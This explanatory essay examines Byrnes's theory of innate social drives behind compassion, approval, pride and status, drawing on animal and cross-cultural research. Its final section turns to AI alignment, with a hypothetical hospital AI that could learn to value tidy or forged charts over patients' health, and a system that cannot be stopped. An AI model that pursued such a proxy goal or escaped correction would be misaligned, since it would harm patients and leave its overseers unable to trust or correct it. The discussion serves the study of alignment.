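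An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that the human brainstem has a detector for receiving eye contact, and that similar detectors respond when someone turns to face you. Such detectors would be useful to many animals. For example, a mouse hiding from a fox should start running once the fox turns towards it. Eye contact also raises arousal, which increases the circuit's output, and someone who is looking you in the eye is probably thinking about you.

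Suppose the circuit produces a reward of 1 when Rita is pleased while looking at you, and 0.2 when you notice from across the room that something else has pleased her. If the brain divides value among concepts the way it divides fear of the spider, the thought "Rita is pleased" will gain a value of 0.2, and "with me" will add 0.8. You would then care a little about her happiness and much more about her approval. Other proportions would produce a different mix of compassion and desire for approval.

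A reader asked how the brainstem could detect that someone's words were meant for you. Byrnes replied that it doesn't have to, because people orient towards sounds that are loud, high-pitched or close, and anyone who wants your attention has learned to make such sounds. Your name gets your attention because one of your predictors has learned that it is worth turning round for.

*Social drives 1*, a follow-up that Byrnes published in November 2025, divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

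| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy reward*: you want them to feel good | *Approval reward*: you want them to feel good about you |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude reward*: you want them to suffer | *Provocation reward*: you want to pick a fight |

This offers an answer to the puzzle about Rita's political remark. She is speaking to you, so the social attention reflex is active. You understand from the remark that she finds you tiresome, and a friend's displeasure with you is unpleasant.

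But contempt can be enjoyable. If your friend Rita enjoys mocking you, she feels pleasure while thinking about you, so the circuit should make her mockery feel like praise. Byrnes could reply that mockery temporarily makes her an enemy, so her pleasure would hurt you. But then the friend-or-enemy setting would have to respond to mockery, which brings back the original problem of explaining how an innate circuit could respond to the meaning of a remark.

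Byrnes used to think people wanted approval from those they admired. He now thinks they want it from anyone who makes an interaction feel important, whether or not they admire that person. Both theories fit the behaviour of his nine-year-old son, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. The new theory has more trouble explaining why Byrnes would value Tom Hanks's good opinion above that of an official who could do more for him. "Important" must therefore refer to how much a person excites or intimidates you, rather than how much they can affect your life.

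### How someone becomes a friend

Byrnes says he is unsure what changes the friend-or-enemy setting. He suggests that the setting for a person moves towards "friend" if thoughts of them coincide with good things, such as getting food when you are hungry. This wouldn't require understanding friendship, because a person could gain value the same way a banknote does. A learned predictor could then extend the setting to people who resemble old friends.

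Conflicts of interest would have the opposite effect. In one of Byrnes's examples, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Beth's arguing for sushi threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy.

An experiment described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife College fits the first part of this. People came to care more about someone whose happiness had coincided with their own rewards, even without shared experiences or values. The effect lasted after the rewards stopped.

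Rats also seem to extend goodwill from one individual to others like it. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014), rats could free another rat from a restrainer. They freed strangers of their own strain as readily as cagemates, but didn't free strangers of a different strain. After living with one rat of the other strain, they helped strangers of that strain too. Rats fostered from birth by another strain, with no contact with their own, helped strangers of the foster strain as adults.

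Other studies have had mixed results. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* covers seven studies of strain and familiarity, four of which found that these made a difference. One study found that adult rats favoured their own group but adolescents didn't.

A rat that frees another from a restrainer might want company rather than an end to the other rat's distress. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first taught rats to open the restrainer's door, so that a failure to help couldn't just mean they didn't know how. The rats opened the restrainer more often and sooner when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. So the pleasure of opening doors can't be the whole explanation, but a rat that wanted company would behave the same way.

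Byrnes also cites a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues in which rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze. He doesn't claim that his circuit is needed to explain this study or the restrainer experiments. Rats might instead help because contented rats squeak in a particular way that other rats find innately rewarding. His circuit should also produce flexible spite, but he has found no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to make a disliked rat suffer. They threaten and attack each other, but these are fixed behaviours. Rats might have only the friendly half of the circuit.

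People's feelings don't always fit the division into friends and enemies. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that a close friend's success can hurt, and quoted 1988 research by Tesser and colleagues, who found that being outperformed at something you care about threatens your self-esteem more when the other person is close to you. The reader also mentioned feeling compassion for an injured enemy.

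Byrnes explains envy as starting from frustrated craving. If Sally has a juice box and you don't, seeing it reminds you of juice you can't have, and that unpleasant feeling then shifts your brain's friend-or-enemy setting for Sally towards "enemy". He thinks mixed feelings are rapid changes of attention. The setting for Genghis Khan could flip halfway through a sentence that condemns his killings and then praises his leadership.

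These replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute. If the setting can flip within a second depending on what a person notices, the theory can account for almost any reaction. The same reader complained that Byrnes was adding parts to the model as he went along. Byrnes agreed that explaining things after the fact was a danger, and said that much of his reply was low-confidence brainstorming.

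### Pride and status

The circuit can produce reward even when you are alone. If an important person compliments you and you only realise it an hour after the conversation, you feel pleased when you realise it. Byrnes thinks this happens because a learned predictor can trigger the social attention reflex, and the innate circuit then issues a real reward. If the predictor couldn't do this, the thought of a friend suffering far away would soon stop affecting you, because no reward or punishment would ever follow it.

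In *Social drives 2*, also from November 2025, Byrnes explains pride by proposing that when you imagine someone you look up to seeing what you are doing, you get a faint version of the reward for their approval. After someone important to him praises one of his essays, he feels an urge to reread it. He eventually noticed that as he read each paragraph, he was imagining that person reading and liking it. He guesses that some people turn their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day.

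A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that if imagined admiration is rewarding, people should also be able to feel good by imagining that a suffering friend is happy. Byrnes replied that people can't choose what to believe. For example, someone at a desk in Boston can't make themselves think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar. But on his account, people can feel pride without believing that anyone is watching. The difference may be that people know their friend is suffering, which contradicts the pleasant thought, while nothing contradicts the thought that a friend would be impressed.

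People can avoid sympathy's unpleasantness more easily by looking away than by helping. They can also decide that the sufferer is unimportant, an enemy or not really suffering, or stop seeing them as a person. Byrnes asks why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He thinks it is partly because anxiety holds their attention and partly because they enjoy imagining others admiring their compassion. Approval would also explain why people often feel better after helping than before they noticed the problem, since sympathy alone should bring only relief.

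If being liked and admired is rewarding in itself, people will seek *prestige*, the kind of status that rests on admiration. Byrnes proposes a parallel circuit for *dominance*, the kind of status that rests on fear. In that circuit, another person's apparent fear or submission is rewarding.

Byrnes thinks that when you bring Zoe good news, her pleasure as you tell her is rewarding in itself, and any gain in prestige is incidental. Some people think prestige is always the real aim, and that you enjoy telling her because she will think more highly of you afterwards. Byrnes considers this a minor dispute, because both views predict much the same behaviour.

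Punishing people who break social rules is harder to explain. Mocking someone for dishonesty can win approval from people who value honesty, but only if they already take mockery as a sign that the mocker values honesty too. A reader argued that approval reward could keep such a custom going but couldn't start it. Byrnes accepted that something else has to come first. He suggested that people get angry at those who make their lives worse. Everyone then learns that anger shows what a person objects to, and can express anger to impress others who share the objection.

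### How much of this is established?

Byrnes is much surer of the early steps than of the later ones. He calls the innate detectors and learned predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about his account of how the brain controls attention and learning rates and reads other people's feelings. He describes the circuit for compassion and approval as speculative and "oversimplified at best". In May 2026 he rewrote most of his account of the middle steps to remove errors and muddled thinking.

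The anatomy is also mostly guesswork. Byrnes thinks the predictor that recognises feelings could be in the medial prefrontal cortex, the cingulate cortex or several other places. He suspects the friend-or-enemy neurons are among the many small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied.

Work on loneliness makes a social circuit in the hypothalamus more plausible, but it doesn't support this particular one. Byrnes attributes loneliness to a different circuit, citing a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. Marblestone mentioned hypothalamic circuits that make isolated mice seek company. These show that innate circuits can drive social behaviour, but an animal can satisfy a need for company by finding another animal, without knowing how that animal feels.

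### Other explanations

A reader suggested a simpler alternative to Byrnes's scheme, in which the brain might have an innate detector that reads other people's feelings directly from subtle facial cues. Byrnes objects that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also doubts that fleeting expressions could trigger strong innate reactions, because people are so bad at noticing them. People readily notice other triggers, such as loud noises and foul smells.

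His objection works better against faces than against expressions in general, because blind people can hear laughter and crying. Mineka and Cook's monkeys were distressed the first time they saw another monkey afraid, which suggests that some signs of emotion may need little or no learning to have an effect. A detector for screams wouldn't explain why a polite letter can hurt, but it could supply the correct answers for training a predictor that would explain it. Byrnes's circuit might then be unnecessary for emotions with a distinctive sound or movement.

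Evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby might instead expect specialised mental modules, perhaps one for compassion and another for reputation. Byrnes once treated the desire for approval as a separate drive, and he concedes that evolution could equally well have produced two, three or seven circuits for the behaviour he attributes to one. Separate modules would easily explain why some compassionate people care little for admiration, but positing a module for reputation would still leave the grounding problem unsolved.

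Compassion might also be learned entirely by association, if smiles gain value from being paired with food and comfort, as praise might. The experiment that USC Dornsife describes shows that something like this can happen in adults. But learned values should fade when reward stops, which makes it hard to explain why people go on caring about friends whose happiness no longer brings them anything. In the experiment, the values didn't fade. This kind of learning might fade slowly, or the rewards might have changed the friend-or-enemy setting, after which an innate circuit produced the compassion.

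In Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White's 2001 account of prestige, people benefit from copying those with unusual skill, so they seek them out and defer to them in return for the chance to learn. This explains why people admire the skilled and why being admired is useful. It doesn't explain how a brain recognises another person's admiration, so Byrnes's circuit could be part of the mechanism. The two accounts differ most clearly in whose company and good opinion they predict people will value. If the chance to learn is what matters, a brilliant colleague with no power should count for more than an intimidating boss with no skill, whereas the reverse should hold if arousal is what matters.

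### What would tell them apart

One test would be to record from neurons that respond both to an animal's own pain and to another animal's. Finding these neurons wouldn't be enough to confirm Byrnes's account, because a shared concept of pain would produce the same overlap. The experiment would also have to check whether the neurons still respond to the other animal's pain after the observer has seen it many times without feeling any itself. The response should fade if the predictor is always learning, and persist if its learning rate falls to zero. Byrnes avoids the term "mirror neurons" for such cells because he thinks the research on them is poor.

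The rat experiments could distinguish his circuit from an innate liking for happy squeaks. If rats innately like the sound, they should work to hear a recording of it, even from a strain they have never met. If the reward depends on friendship, they should do so only after living with that strain.

Experiments on people are harder to interpret. A reader proposed measuring cheek and brow muscle activity while people thought about a rival's good and bad qualities in quick succession. If admiration and hostility can't occur together, activity in the two sets of muscles should alternate. Byrnes replied that even if both were active at once, the underlying neurons might be switching too fast for the muscles to show it. He was more interested in whether a nervous speaker's arousal jumps on making eye contact with someone in the audience, but said that the opposite result probably wouldn't change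 his mind about anything important.

He puts more hope in tracing the connections of innate detectors. If researchers found the cells that control the social attention reflex, they could silence those cells in rats and see whether the animals still freed trapped cagemates. If the rats stopped helping but still sought company, that would be good evidence that compassion depends on the reflex and loneliness doesn't. The desire for approval would remain difficult to test this way, because rats can't report whether they feel admired.

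## Why the same drive targets different things in different people and cultures

If genes supply the drives but most of the targets are learned, people with similar drives should end up wanting different things. For example, one child takes pride in catching fish and another in spelling, and the desire to spell is presumably learned. Such differences could come from the strength of people's drives, their experience or the concepts they have available, and each possibility needs its own test.

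Researchers can test whether a drive differs in strength between individuals by giving them all the same training and looking for differences that remain. For example, rats that learned equally well what a lever meant still differed in how strongly it attracted them. Researchers can test the effect of experience by changing an animal's upbringing and seeing whether the drive's target changes, as it did for the lambs raised by goats. They can't assign children to families at random, but they can use adoption and migration as rough substitutes.

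Differences in what people target also depend on which concepts they have. You can't be ashamed of a bad credit rating without knowing what a credit rating is. One test would be to explain credit ratings to someone who has a bad one but doesn't know what it is, with no reward or punishment attached, and see whether they feel ashamed at once. If they do, they lacked only the concept. If the shame comes only after a bank has turned them down, experience mattered as well.

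### Learning to like chilli

People don't have to learn to dislike the burn of chilli. In *Innateness in Mind*, Carruthers uses chilli to explain why "innate" doesn't mean "unalterable". He says conditioning can turn the initial dislike of chilli and of bitter tastes into enjoyment.

The psychologist Paul Rozin contrasted children in Mexico, who come to like chilli, with rats, which almost never do. If the burn became pleasant simply by accompanying nourishing food, rats should come to like it too, because they readily learn about flavours. So something else probably helps the children. They see parents and older siblings eating chilli, and may win admiration for managing it. They can also work out that the burn does no damage, which may be beyond a rat. Comparing children with rats can't separate these two explanations, because children differ from rats in both respects.

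People who love chilli still seem to have the innate reaction to its burn, since they don't enjoy getting hot salsa in their eyes. So perhaps they have learned to value eating chilli, while their drive to avoid pain stays the same. But their mouths may also have become less sensitive from eating it often, in which case comparing the mouth with the eye isn't fair.

### What raises status in 14 countries

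People who want admiration can pursue very different things, depending on what those around them admire. In *Human Status Criteria*, Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020) asked 2,751 people in 14 countries to rate, from −4 to +4, how 240 acts, traits and events would affect someone's status and reputation among their peers. Nearly all participants rated each item once for men and once for women. The samples ranged from 84 people in Poland to 505 in the United States.

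Being a trusted member of the group was the most helpful item, with an average score of 3.05 across countries. Being intelligent scored 2.96, and getting into a prestigious university scored 2.95. Being known as a thief was the most harmful, at −3.30, followed by being unclean, at −2.96.

Buss and colleagues also asked two small groups of Americans to rate the same items for their effect on status alone or reputation alone. These ratings closely matched those from every country, with correlations that averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

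That is a lot of agreement, but the choice of items made it more likely. Participants judged that 123 of the items raise status and 117 lower it. Two countries that agreed only on which items raise status and which lower it would produce a substantial correlation, even if they ranked the status-raising items in completely different orders. The figures also compare each country only with Americans, so they don't directly show how well Zimbabwe agrees with Japan.

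The same trait could affect status very differently across countries. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that practising witchcraft damaged a person's status in Zimbabwe and Eritrea but had almost no effect in Estonia, Russia or the United States. A good sense of humour raised status everywhere, but the effect was large in Poland, moderate in China, South Korea and Japan, and slight in Eritrea. Standards also differed by sex, with virginity lowering a man's status and raising a woman's.

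Witchcraft looks like a case where it matters which concepts people have. If you don't believe a neighbour can harm your child with a spell, you have no reason to think less of the neighbour for trying. Humour must differ for another reason, because people in all these countries know what a joke is.

Similar experiences can lead people in different countries to admire the same things, so agreement between countries doesn't show that genes specify what people admire. A prestigious university came third, though no gene could specify one. The participants averaged about 23 years old in the countries that recorded age, and a university place may bring young people similar advantages almost everywhere.

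Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, looked for a simpler pattern behind the 240 items. They asked 515 Americans what each item reveals about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and to harm them. Each of these four judgements predicted status on its own. The researchers then estimated how much each one added when the other three stayed the same.

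The ability and willingness to benefit others remained strong predictors of status, with coefficients between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to harm others had a coefficient of 0.11 for men and 0.06 for women, and only the men's coefficient was clearly above zero. Willingness to harm had no reliable effect for either sex. Durkee and colleagues report that the four judgements together explained 90 per cent of the variation in status across countries.

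People may admire different things partly because different things are useful to them. Where families depend on hunting, a good hunter benefits more people. A child with an innate desire for approval could learn what the local adults find useful, so genes wouldn't need to specify it. Buss and colleagues interpret their results differently. They expect evolution to have produced many specific mechanisms for judging status, one for each kind of problem that other people could cause or solve. Adults' ratings can't show which view is right, because innate and learned standards would look the same by adulthood.

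Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2021), in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, disputed the conclusion that harm matters so little. The same traits often make a person both helpful and dangerous. Physical strength, for example, is useful to a friend in a fight and threatening to everyone else, so the two effects are hard to estimate separately. People might also give way to a bully without believing that bullying improves his reputation. And the study measured what people think earns status, not how much they want status. Byrnes's proposed drive to be feared could therefore exist even if frightening people earns no admiration.

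### Does shame follow local opinion?

If people learn what to be ashamed of from those around them, their shame should match local opinion. *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* (Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 899 people in 15 small communities, in countries including Ecuador, Nigeria, Nepal, Mongolia and Japan.

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios about discreditable acts, traits or circumstances, such as stealing from the community or being ugly. In each community, they randomly assigned people to two groups. One group rated how negatively they would view someone of their own sex in each scenario. The other rated how much shame they would feel in the same situation. The shame questions didn't mention what other people might think.

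The researchers averaged each set of ratings for each scenario. The two sets of averages were positively correlated in all 15 communities, with a mean correlation of 0.84 and a range from 0.69 to 0.94. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so the match can't have come from people trying to be consistent. An earlier study in the United States, India and Israel had found a similar match for shame but not for sadness or anxiety, so the result doesn't seem to apply to every unpleasant feeling.

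Sznycer and colleagues conclude that shame is a universal part of human biology that evolved to stop people from doing things that would lose them other people's help. The study supports a universal link between shame and disapproval, but provides less evidence about how people know what others will disapprove of.

People's shame also matched the opinions of foreign audiences. Neither geographical closeness nor similarity in language or religion explained how strongly communities matched. We would expect this if people everywhere were born with the same sense of what is shameful. But theft and laziness create problems for neighbours in any small community, so people in different communities could learn similar standards independently.

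The scenarios' wording also made agreement more likely. The researchers used general descriptions, such as "He is lazy" rather than "He fishes only once a week", so that the scenarios would work everywhere. People in a fishing village and a farming village might be equally ashamed of laziness but disagree about who is lazy. The general wording leaves out much of what a child has to learn.

Pride gives clearer evidence of local learning. *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies* (Sznycer and others, 2018) found that pride correlated with the values of local audiences at 0.66 on average, but with those of other communities at only 0.29. The research covered ten societies in Central and South America, Africa and Asia, according to a summary, *The architecture of pride is a cultural universal* (2018). If people took pride in a fixed, innate list of achievements,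 local values shouldn't predict their pride so much better than other communities' values do. The weaker correlation with other communities' values could still reflect some shared standards, whether innate or learned.

Neither study shows that local opinion causes shame. People in the same village share customs, stories and practical problems, which could shape their shame and their judgement of others separately. Following migrants would be more informative. If their shame gradually came to match the opinions of their new neighbours, experience would be the best explanation. If it changed as soon as they learned what the neighbours thought, they would have lacked only that information.

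People in the same community can also differ in how much disapproval hurts them. Sznycer and colleagues mention psychopathy, in which people seem to care extremely little about losing others' good opinion, and social anxiety, in which they seem to care intensely. This looks like a difference in the strength of a drive, which could be partly genetic.

### Do heritable values contradict learning?

*Shard theory*, developed by Turner and Quintin Pope, holds that values grow out of fairly simple innate reward circuits as a person learns. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised it because he thinks research on twins counts against theories in which people learn most of their values.

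Miller's main evidence is *heritability*, the share of the differences between people in a particular population that is associated with genetic differences between them. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins. Suppose political views correlate at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. Identical twins share almost all the DNA that varies between people, while fraternal twins share about half of it. The simplest method therefore doubles the difference between the correlations, giving a heritability of 0.4.

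Miller lists political, religious and moral values, tastes in food and preferences in a partner as partly heritable. He cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 human traits, based on more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which heritability averaged 0.49 and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Heritability often rises with age. One study found that it rose for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven. Miller argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a few simple circuits before birth and learning did the rest.

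Byrnes, who finds twin studies convincing, replied that genes could affect values by changing how rewarding people find various experiences. He imagines a girl whose innate drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. As a sheltered child she never hears any, so she isn't an authoritarian. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, so she is more likely to have found the ideas that suit her. Her genes therefore influence her politics more as she gets older, though no gene represents a political idea.

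This explains how heritability could rise with age, but Byrnes admits he doesn't know what sort of innate reward would make someone receptive to authoritarianism. Until someone identifies one, the story about Alice shows only that such a route is possible.

Byrnes also points out that a person likes thousands of particular things. His include a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani. Nobody supposes that each liking has its own gene. Genes for taste might contribute to liking the chocolate, and a first kiss beside the river would make anyone like it more.

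Miller also objects that genes build hearts and spines without inspecting a finished one, so he sees no reason why they couldn't build a fear of death. He argues that our failure to imagine how they do it is no evidence that they can't. Turner agrees that evolution can make people avoid death, but doubts that it does so through a dedicated detector for the concept of death, because that concept, unlike a heart, probably doesn't form in a predictable place.

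Heritability can't settle this disagreement, because it measures how much genetic differences matter, not how they work. Pope himself expects genes to account for about half of the variation in values, and says shard theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism. If both sides expect a figure near one half, a result near one half doesn't favour either side.

Heritability also depends on the population. In a Mexican town where everyone grows up with chilli, genetic differences might explain most of the variation in how much people like it. The difference between that town and one where nobody eats chilli could still be entirely due to experience. Twin studies usually take place within one culture, so they don't measure the effect of growing up in another. If everyone had the same innate hunger circuit, that circuit would contribute nothing to heritability, even though it depends on genes.

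Miller includes anxiety disorders, some of which are phobias of particular things, among the heritable conditions. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do in their fear of spiders, their genes might make the innate spider detector more sensitive, strengthen arousal in general, or make any fear easier to learn. Researchers could compare the twins' other fears to separate the first possibility from the other two. If the genes affect only the detector, someone whose identical twin fears spiders should be more likely to fear spiders but no more likely to fear heights. If the genes affect arousal or learning, that person should be more likely to fear heights too.

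Even a genetic effect limited to spiders wouldn't prove that genes act directly on the learned concept of a spider, because a more sensitive detector for moving legs would produce the same pattern. Reactions to the word "spider" in people who had never seen one would be better evidence, but enough such people would be hard to find.

### How one circuit might produce different people

In Byrnes's experience, some people are driven much more by compassion than by a desire for approval, or the reverse. This is hard to explain if one circuit produces both, as he proposes, because people with a strong version of it should be strongly driven by both. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he suggests that the difference depends on which situations activate the circuit most.

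He imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts when she notices someone at the edge of her vision or overhears a distant conversation, but reacts reliably when someone looks her in the eye or tries to get her attention. The circuit is mostly active when the other person is thinking about her, so she learns to value people being pleased with her more than people being pleased in general.

In the earlier example, you valued Rita's happiness at 0.2 and her approval at a further 0.8. If Phoebe gets a reward of 1 when Rita is pleased while looking at her, but only 0.05 when Rita is pleased across the room, she will value Rita's happiness at 0.05 and her approval at a further 0.95. A small difference in what catches Phoebe's attention has made her care a quarter as much as you do about how Rita feels in general.

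Byrnes thinks the opposite may happen in many autistic people. On his account, their arousal is easily triggered, so they respond strongly even to people nearby who aren't looking at them. Eye contact can be so overwhelming that they avoid it. They would then have fewer chances to learn to value approval, while their compassion would be closer to typical. He is unsure whether he has their motives right, and autism varies so much that one explanation is unlikely to fit everyone.

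He hasn't tested either explanation. Researchers could measure how much people's pupils widen, a rough sign of arousal, when someone makes eye contact and when someone just walks past. The difference should predict whether a person seeks approval more than they show compassion. Ideally, researchers would start with young children and follow them as they grow up, because an adult who already craves approval may react to eye contact for that reason.

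### Two routes to pride in wine

People who want approval equally may still take pride in different things. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur.

In the "person-first" route, Bob admires people who think wine expertise is wonderful. When he talks about wine, their approval, real or imagined, is rewarding, and he starts to think of himself as someone who knows about wine.

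In the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving the taste of wine, regardless of anyone's opinion. When he meets or reads about a wine enthusiast, his excitement about wine spreads to that person, and he begins to admire them. He then wants to be the kind of person they would admire. His love of wine has influenced whose approval he wants, whereas in the person-first route his feelings about the people come before his interest in wine.

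Byrnes also suggests that Bob's own pleasure in wine might affect how he imagines other people feeling about it. Byrnes once explained this as the mistaken belief that others share one's tastes, but he now suspects that two thoughts interfere even when Bob knows his friends prefer beer. Byrnes says he is still unclear on some of the details.

No experiment has tested either route, but they imply different outcomes if Bob moves to a town where everyone is indifferent to wine. If his pride came from his friends, it should weaken as he makes new ones, but if it came from loving wine, he should keep it longer and look for other enthusiasts. Most real cases would be hard to classify because wine lovers soon make friends who love wine. Byrnes regards the routes as two ends of a spectrum. A Mexican child's pride in eating chilli, for example, might come first from admired relatives and later from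 liking the taste.

### Who counts as someone to sympathise with

People also differ in whose feelings matter to them. Byrnes thinks that as we learn, our innate responses to other people reliably extend to our families and reliably fail to extend to bacteria. Cases such as flies fall in between, because their feelings matter to some people and not to others.

He calls failing to sympathise with a person a false negative, and worrying about a teddy bear's welfare a false positive. These labels depend on a judgement about who deserves sympathy, and the innate detectors for other people can't register whether a bee feels pain.

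Learning can change who receives sympathy without changing the detectors. Byrnes describes people who think of bees as little machines until they read an essay about them, or until their friends and heroes start to care about bees. Then they start to care too. The change can also go the other way. The essay might give readers a concept they lacked, that a bee could suffer, and the friends' approval might encourage caring. To separate these influences, researchers could give people the same information about bees either privately or in the company of admired friends who already care about bees.

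Motives also affect what people feel sympathy for, because people can avoid the unpleasantness of sympathy by looking away. Byrnes thinks people constantly choose, without noticing, whether to empathise or look away, and tend to choose whichever feels better overall. Someone who eats meat has a reason to avoid thinking about a pig's feelings, and someone whose friends are vegetarians has a reason to think about them.

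On Byrnes's account, sympathy for an enemy can fail in two ways. A soldier may recognise that the enemy is suffering and enjoy it, or he may stop thinking of the enemy as someone with feelings, in which case the suffering should leave him indifferent. Humiliating a prisoner fits hatred better than indifference, since a soldier would get little satisfaction from humiliating someone he thinks can't feel it. Propaganda that compares people to insects might therefore make killing them easier without making it enjoyable.

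Byrnes offers these ideas without supporting experiments, but researchers could test the part about motivated attention. They could tell half of a group of volunteers that they will have to decide whether to give some of their own money to help a stranger, then show the whole group a film of that stranger in pain. If people avoid sympathy when it is costly, the volunteers who expect the decision should look at the stranger less and judge the pain milder than the others do.

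## Does the brain show that goals can be pointed at learned concepts?

Someone who starts to care about bees after reading an essay has acquired a goal that depends on a learned concept. AI researchers would like to produce such goals on purpose, and some treat people as an *existence proof*, meaning that such goals must be possible because people already have them. How encouraging this is depends on what exactly happens in people when they acquire these goals.

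Suppose a hospital trains an AI system and wants it to care about patients' health. "The brain proves this can work" could mean any of three things:

- A learned concept can become a goal. The system pursues something in the world rather than its own reward, but the goal might turn out to be tidy charts or short waiting lists.
- The intended concept becomes the goal. The system pursues health, even though tidy charts went along with health throughout its training.
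- The goal lasts. The system still pursues health when it knows far more than its makers and nobody can stop it from doing something else.

Animals can learn either the intended goal or a different one, and an unintended goal can last. Rats that fell ill after eating a food responded less to the sound that signaled it, so they had been after that particular food, which was the target the researchers had chosen. The rams raised by goats also learned a target and kept it through three years among sheep, but it was the wrong one for producing lambs.

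### Why the human case looks hopeful

If Turner is right that genes can't pick out the concept of a brother, then fairly simple reward circuits and a lifetime of learning must be enough to make most people love their brothers. In July 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope urged other researchers to find out how this happens. Most people care about their friends and relatives. Most would refuse to have their reward circuits stimulated if it meant a relative's death, and they go on loving a dog after learning that it is made of cells. Something in the brain causes all this, so researchers know there is a mechanism to find, but they don't know whether a mathematical definition of a perfect goal exists.

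A critic answered that many researchers had already considered how people come to care for one another and concluded that the mechanisms wouldn't carry over to machines. A defender replied that nobody understands those mechanisms well enough to judge. They might carry over, just as the aerodynamics that keeps birds up also works for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton.

Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) argues that learning within a human lifetime is a better guide to AI training than evolution is. Evolution shaped a person's reward circuits and learning rules, which then produced the person's values. Training an AI is more like the second step, because it adjusts the system's thinking directly. There is also far more evidence about human learning, since billions of people have grown up with slightly different circuits in different surroundings, whereas the species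 evolved only once. Pope gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in his thinking about how training shapes goals, and evolution about 4 per cent. He called these numbers "not very deeply considered", and later shifted much of the weight to experiments on machine learning.

Pope concludes from individual lives that people's values have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up with dogs and loved them probably doesn't want a future without dogs. This is good evidence that a learned concept can become a goal. It also suggests that the goal isn't random, and a developer couldn't aim for a particular goal if it were.

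But Pope says he isn't claiming that people are aligned with their reward circuits. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them as much reward as their brain can register if it also killed a member of their family. This is good news for anyone who wants an AI to care about the world, but less so for the hospital. Reward was its only way to specify what it wanted, and the human case suggests that a learner may come to care about something that merely accompanied the reward.

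In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone is also hopeful, but about research. He expects some of the most relevant ideas for alignment to come from studying how the steering subsystem trains the rest of the brain. He could be right even if the brain is unreliable at directing drives at learned concepts, since engineers can still learn from a mechanism that sometimes fails.

### Why Yudkowsky isn't reassured

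Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for many years. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect such systems to kill everyone. In item 19, he argues that nobody knows how to use rewards and other training signals to make a system's goal refer to particular things in the world, rather than to fairly shallow functions of its reward and sense data. In his example, no rule about a webcam's picture can guarantee that the world outside it is safe, because a dangerous world could produce the same picture. Likewise, a hospital that calculates reward from patients' charts will give the same reward for well-forged charts as for healthy patients.

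In item 19, Yudkowsky allows that learned concepts can become goals. He says a trained system's goal could come to point at something in its environment "by accident", and that humans "ended up pointing to their environments at least partially", though they also have many motivations directed at their own internal states. He applies "by accident" to trained systems in general, but he clearly thinks the human case doesn't give engineers a method either.

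So a mother's love for her child doesn't refute him, because it shows only that a drive can have a target, and he denies that anyone can choose the target. Turner and Pope can still object that "accident" poorly describes something that happens in nearly every family. An outcome that regular has a cause, and someone who understood the cause might be able to use it to choose the target. Item 19 would then describe what people knew in 2022, and later research could make it out of date.

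Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, extend the warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the human taste for sweet things as one example. When the sweetest things around were fruit and honey, this taste led people to much the same foods as a desire for energy would have. Then people learned to make ice cream and the artificial sweetener sucralose. An observer of early humans would have struggled to predict that their descendants would want either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be at least as hard to predict what a trained AI will want once it can invent options that never came up in training.

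This argument is mostly about the intended target and whether it lasts. It depends on ice cream being a learned concept that people pursue.

Pope had already answered an earlier version of the example in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope argued that eating ice cream activates a person's reward circuits, so we should expect them to learn to want it. On this view, the value matches the reward, and a developer can avoid the problem by not rewarding behaviour they don't want. A critic asked which part of the brain detects that ice cream is a mistake and withholds the reward. The brain has no such part, but a developer would need an equivalent to follow Pope's advice.

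Both of them are partly right, because a goal can miss its target in two ways. The reward can go to the wrong thing, as with sweeteners, or the learner can attach value to the wrong part of what was rewarded. The child who became afraid of the basement made the second kind of mistake, since the spider detector worked perfectly. A developer who fixed every mistake in the reward would still have the second problem, and we can learn little from sweeteners about how bad it is.

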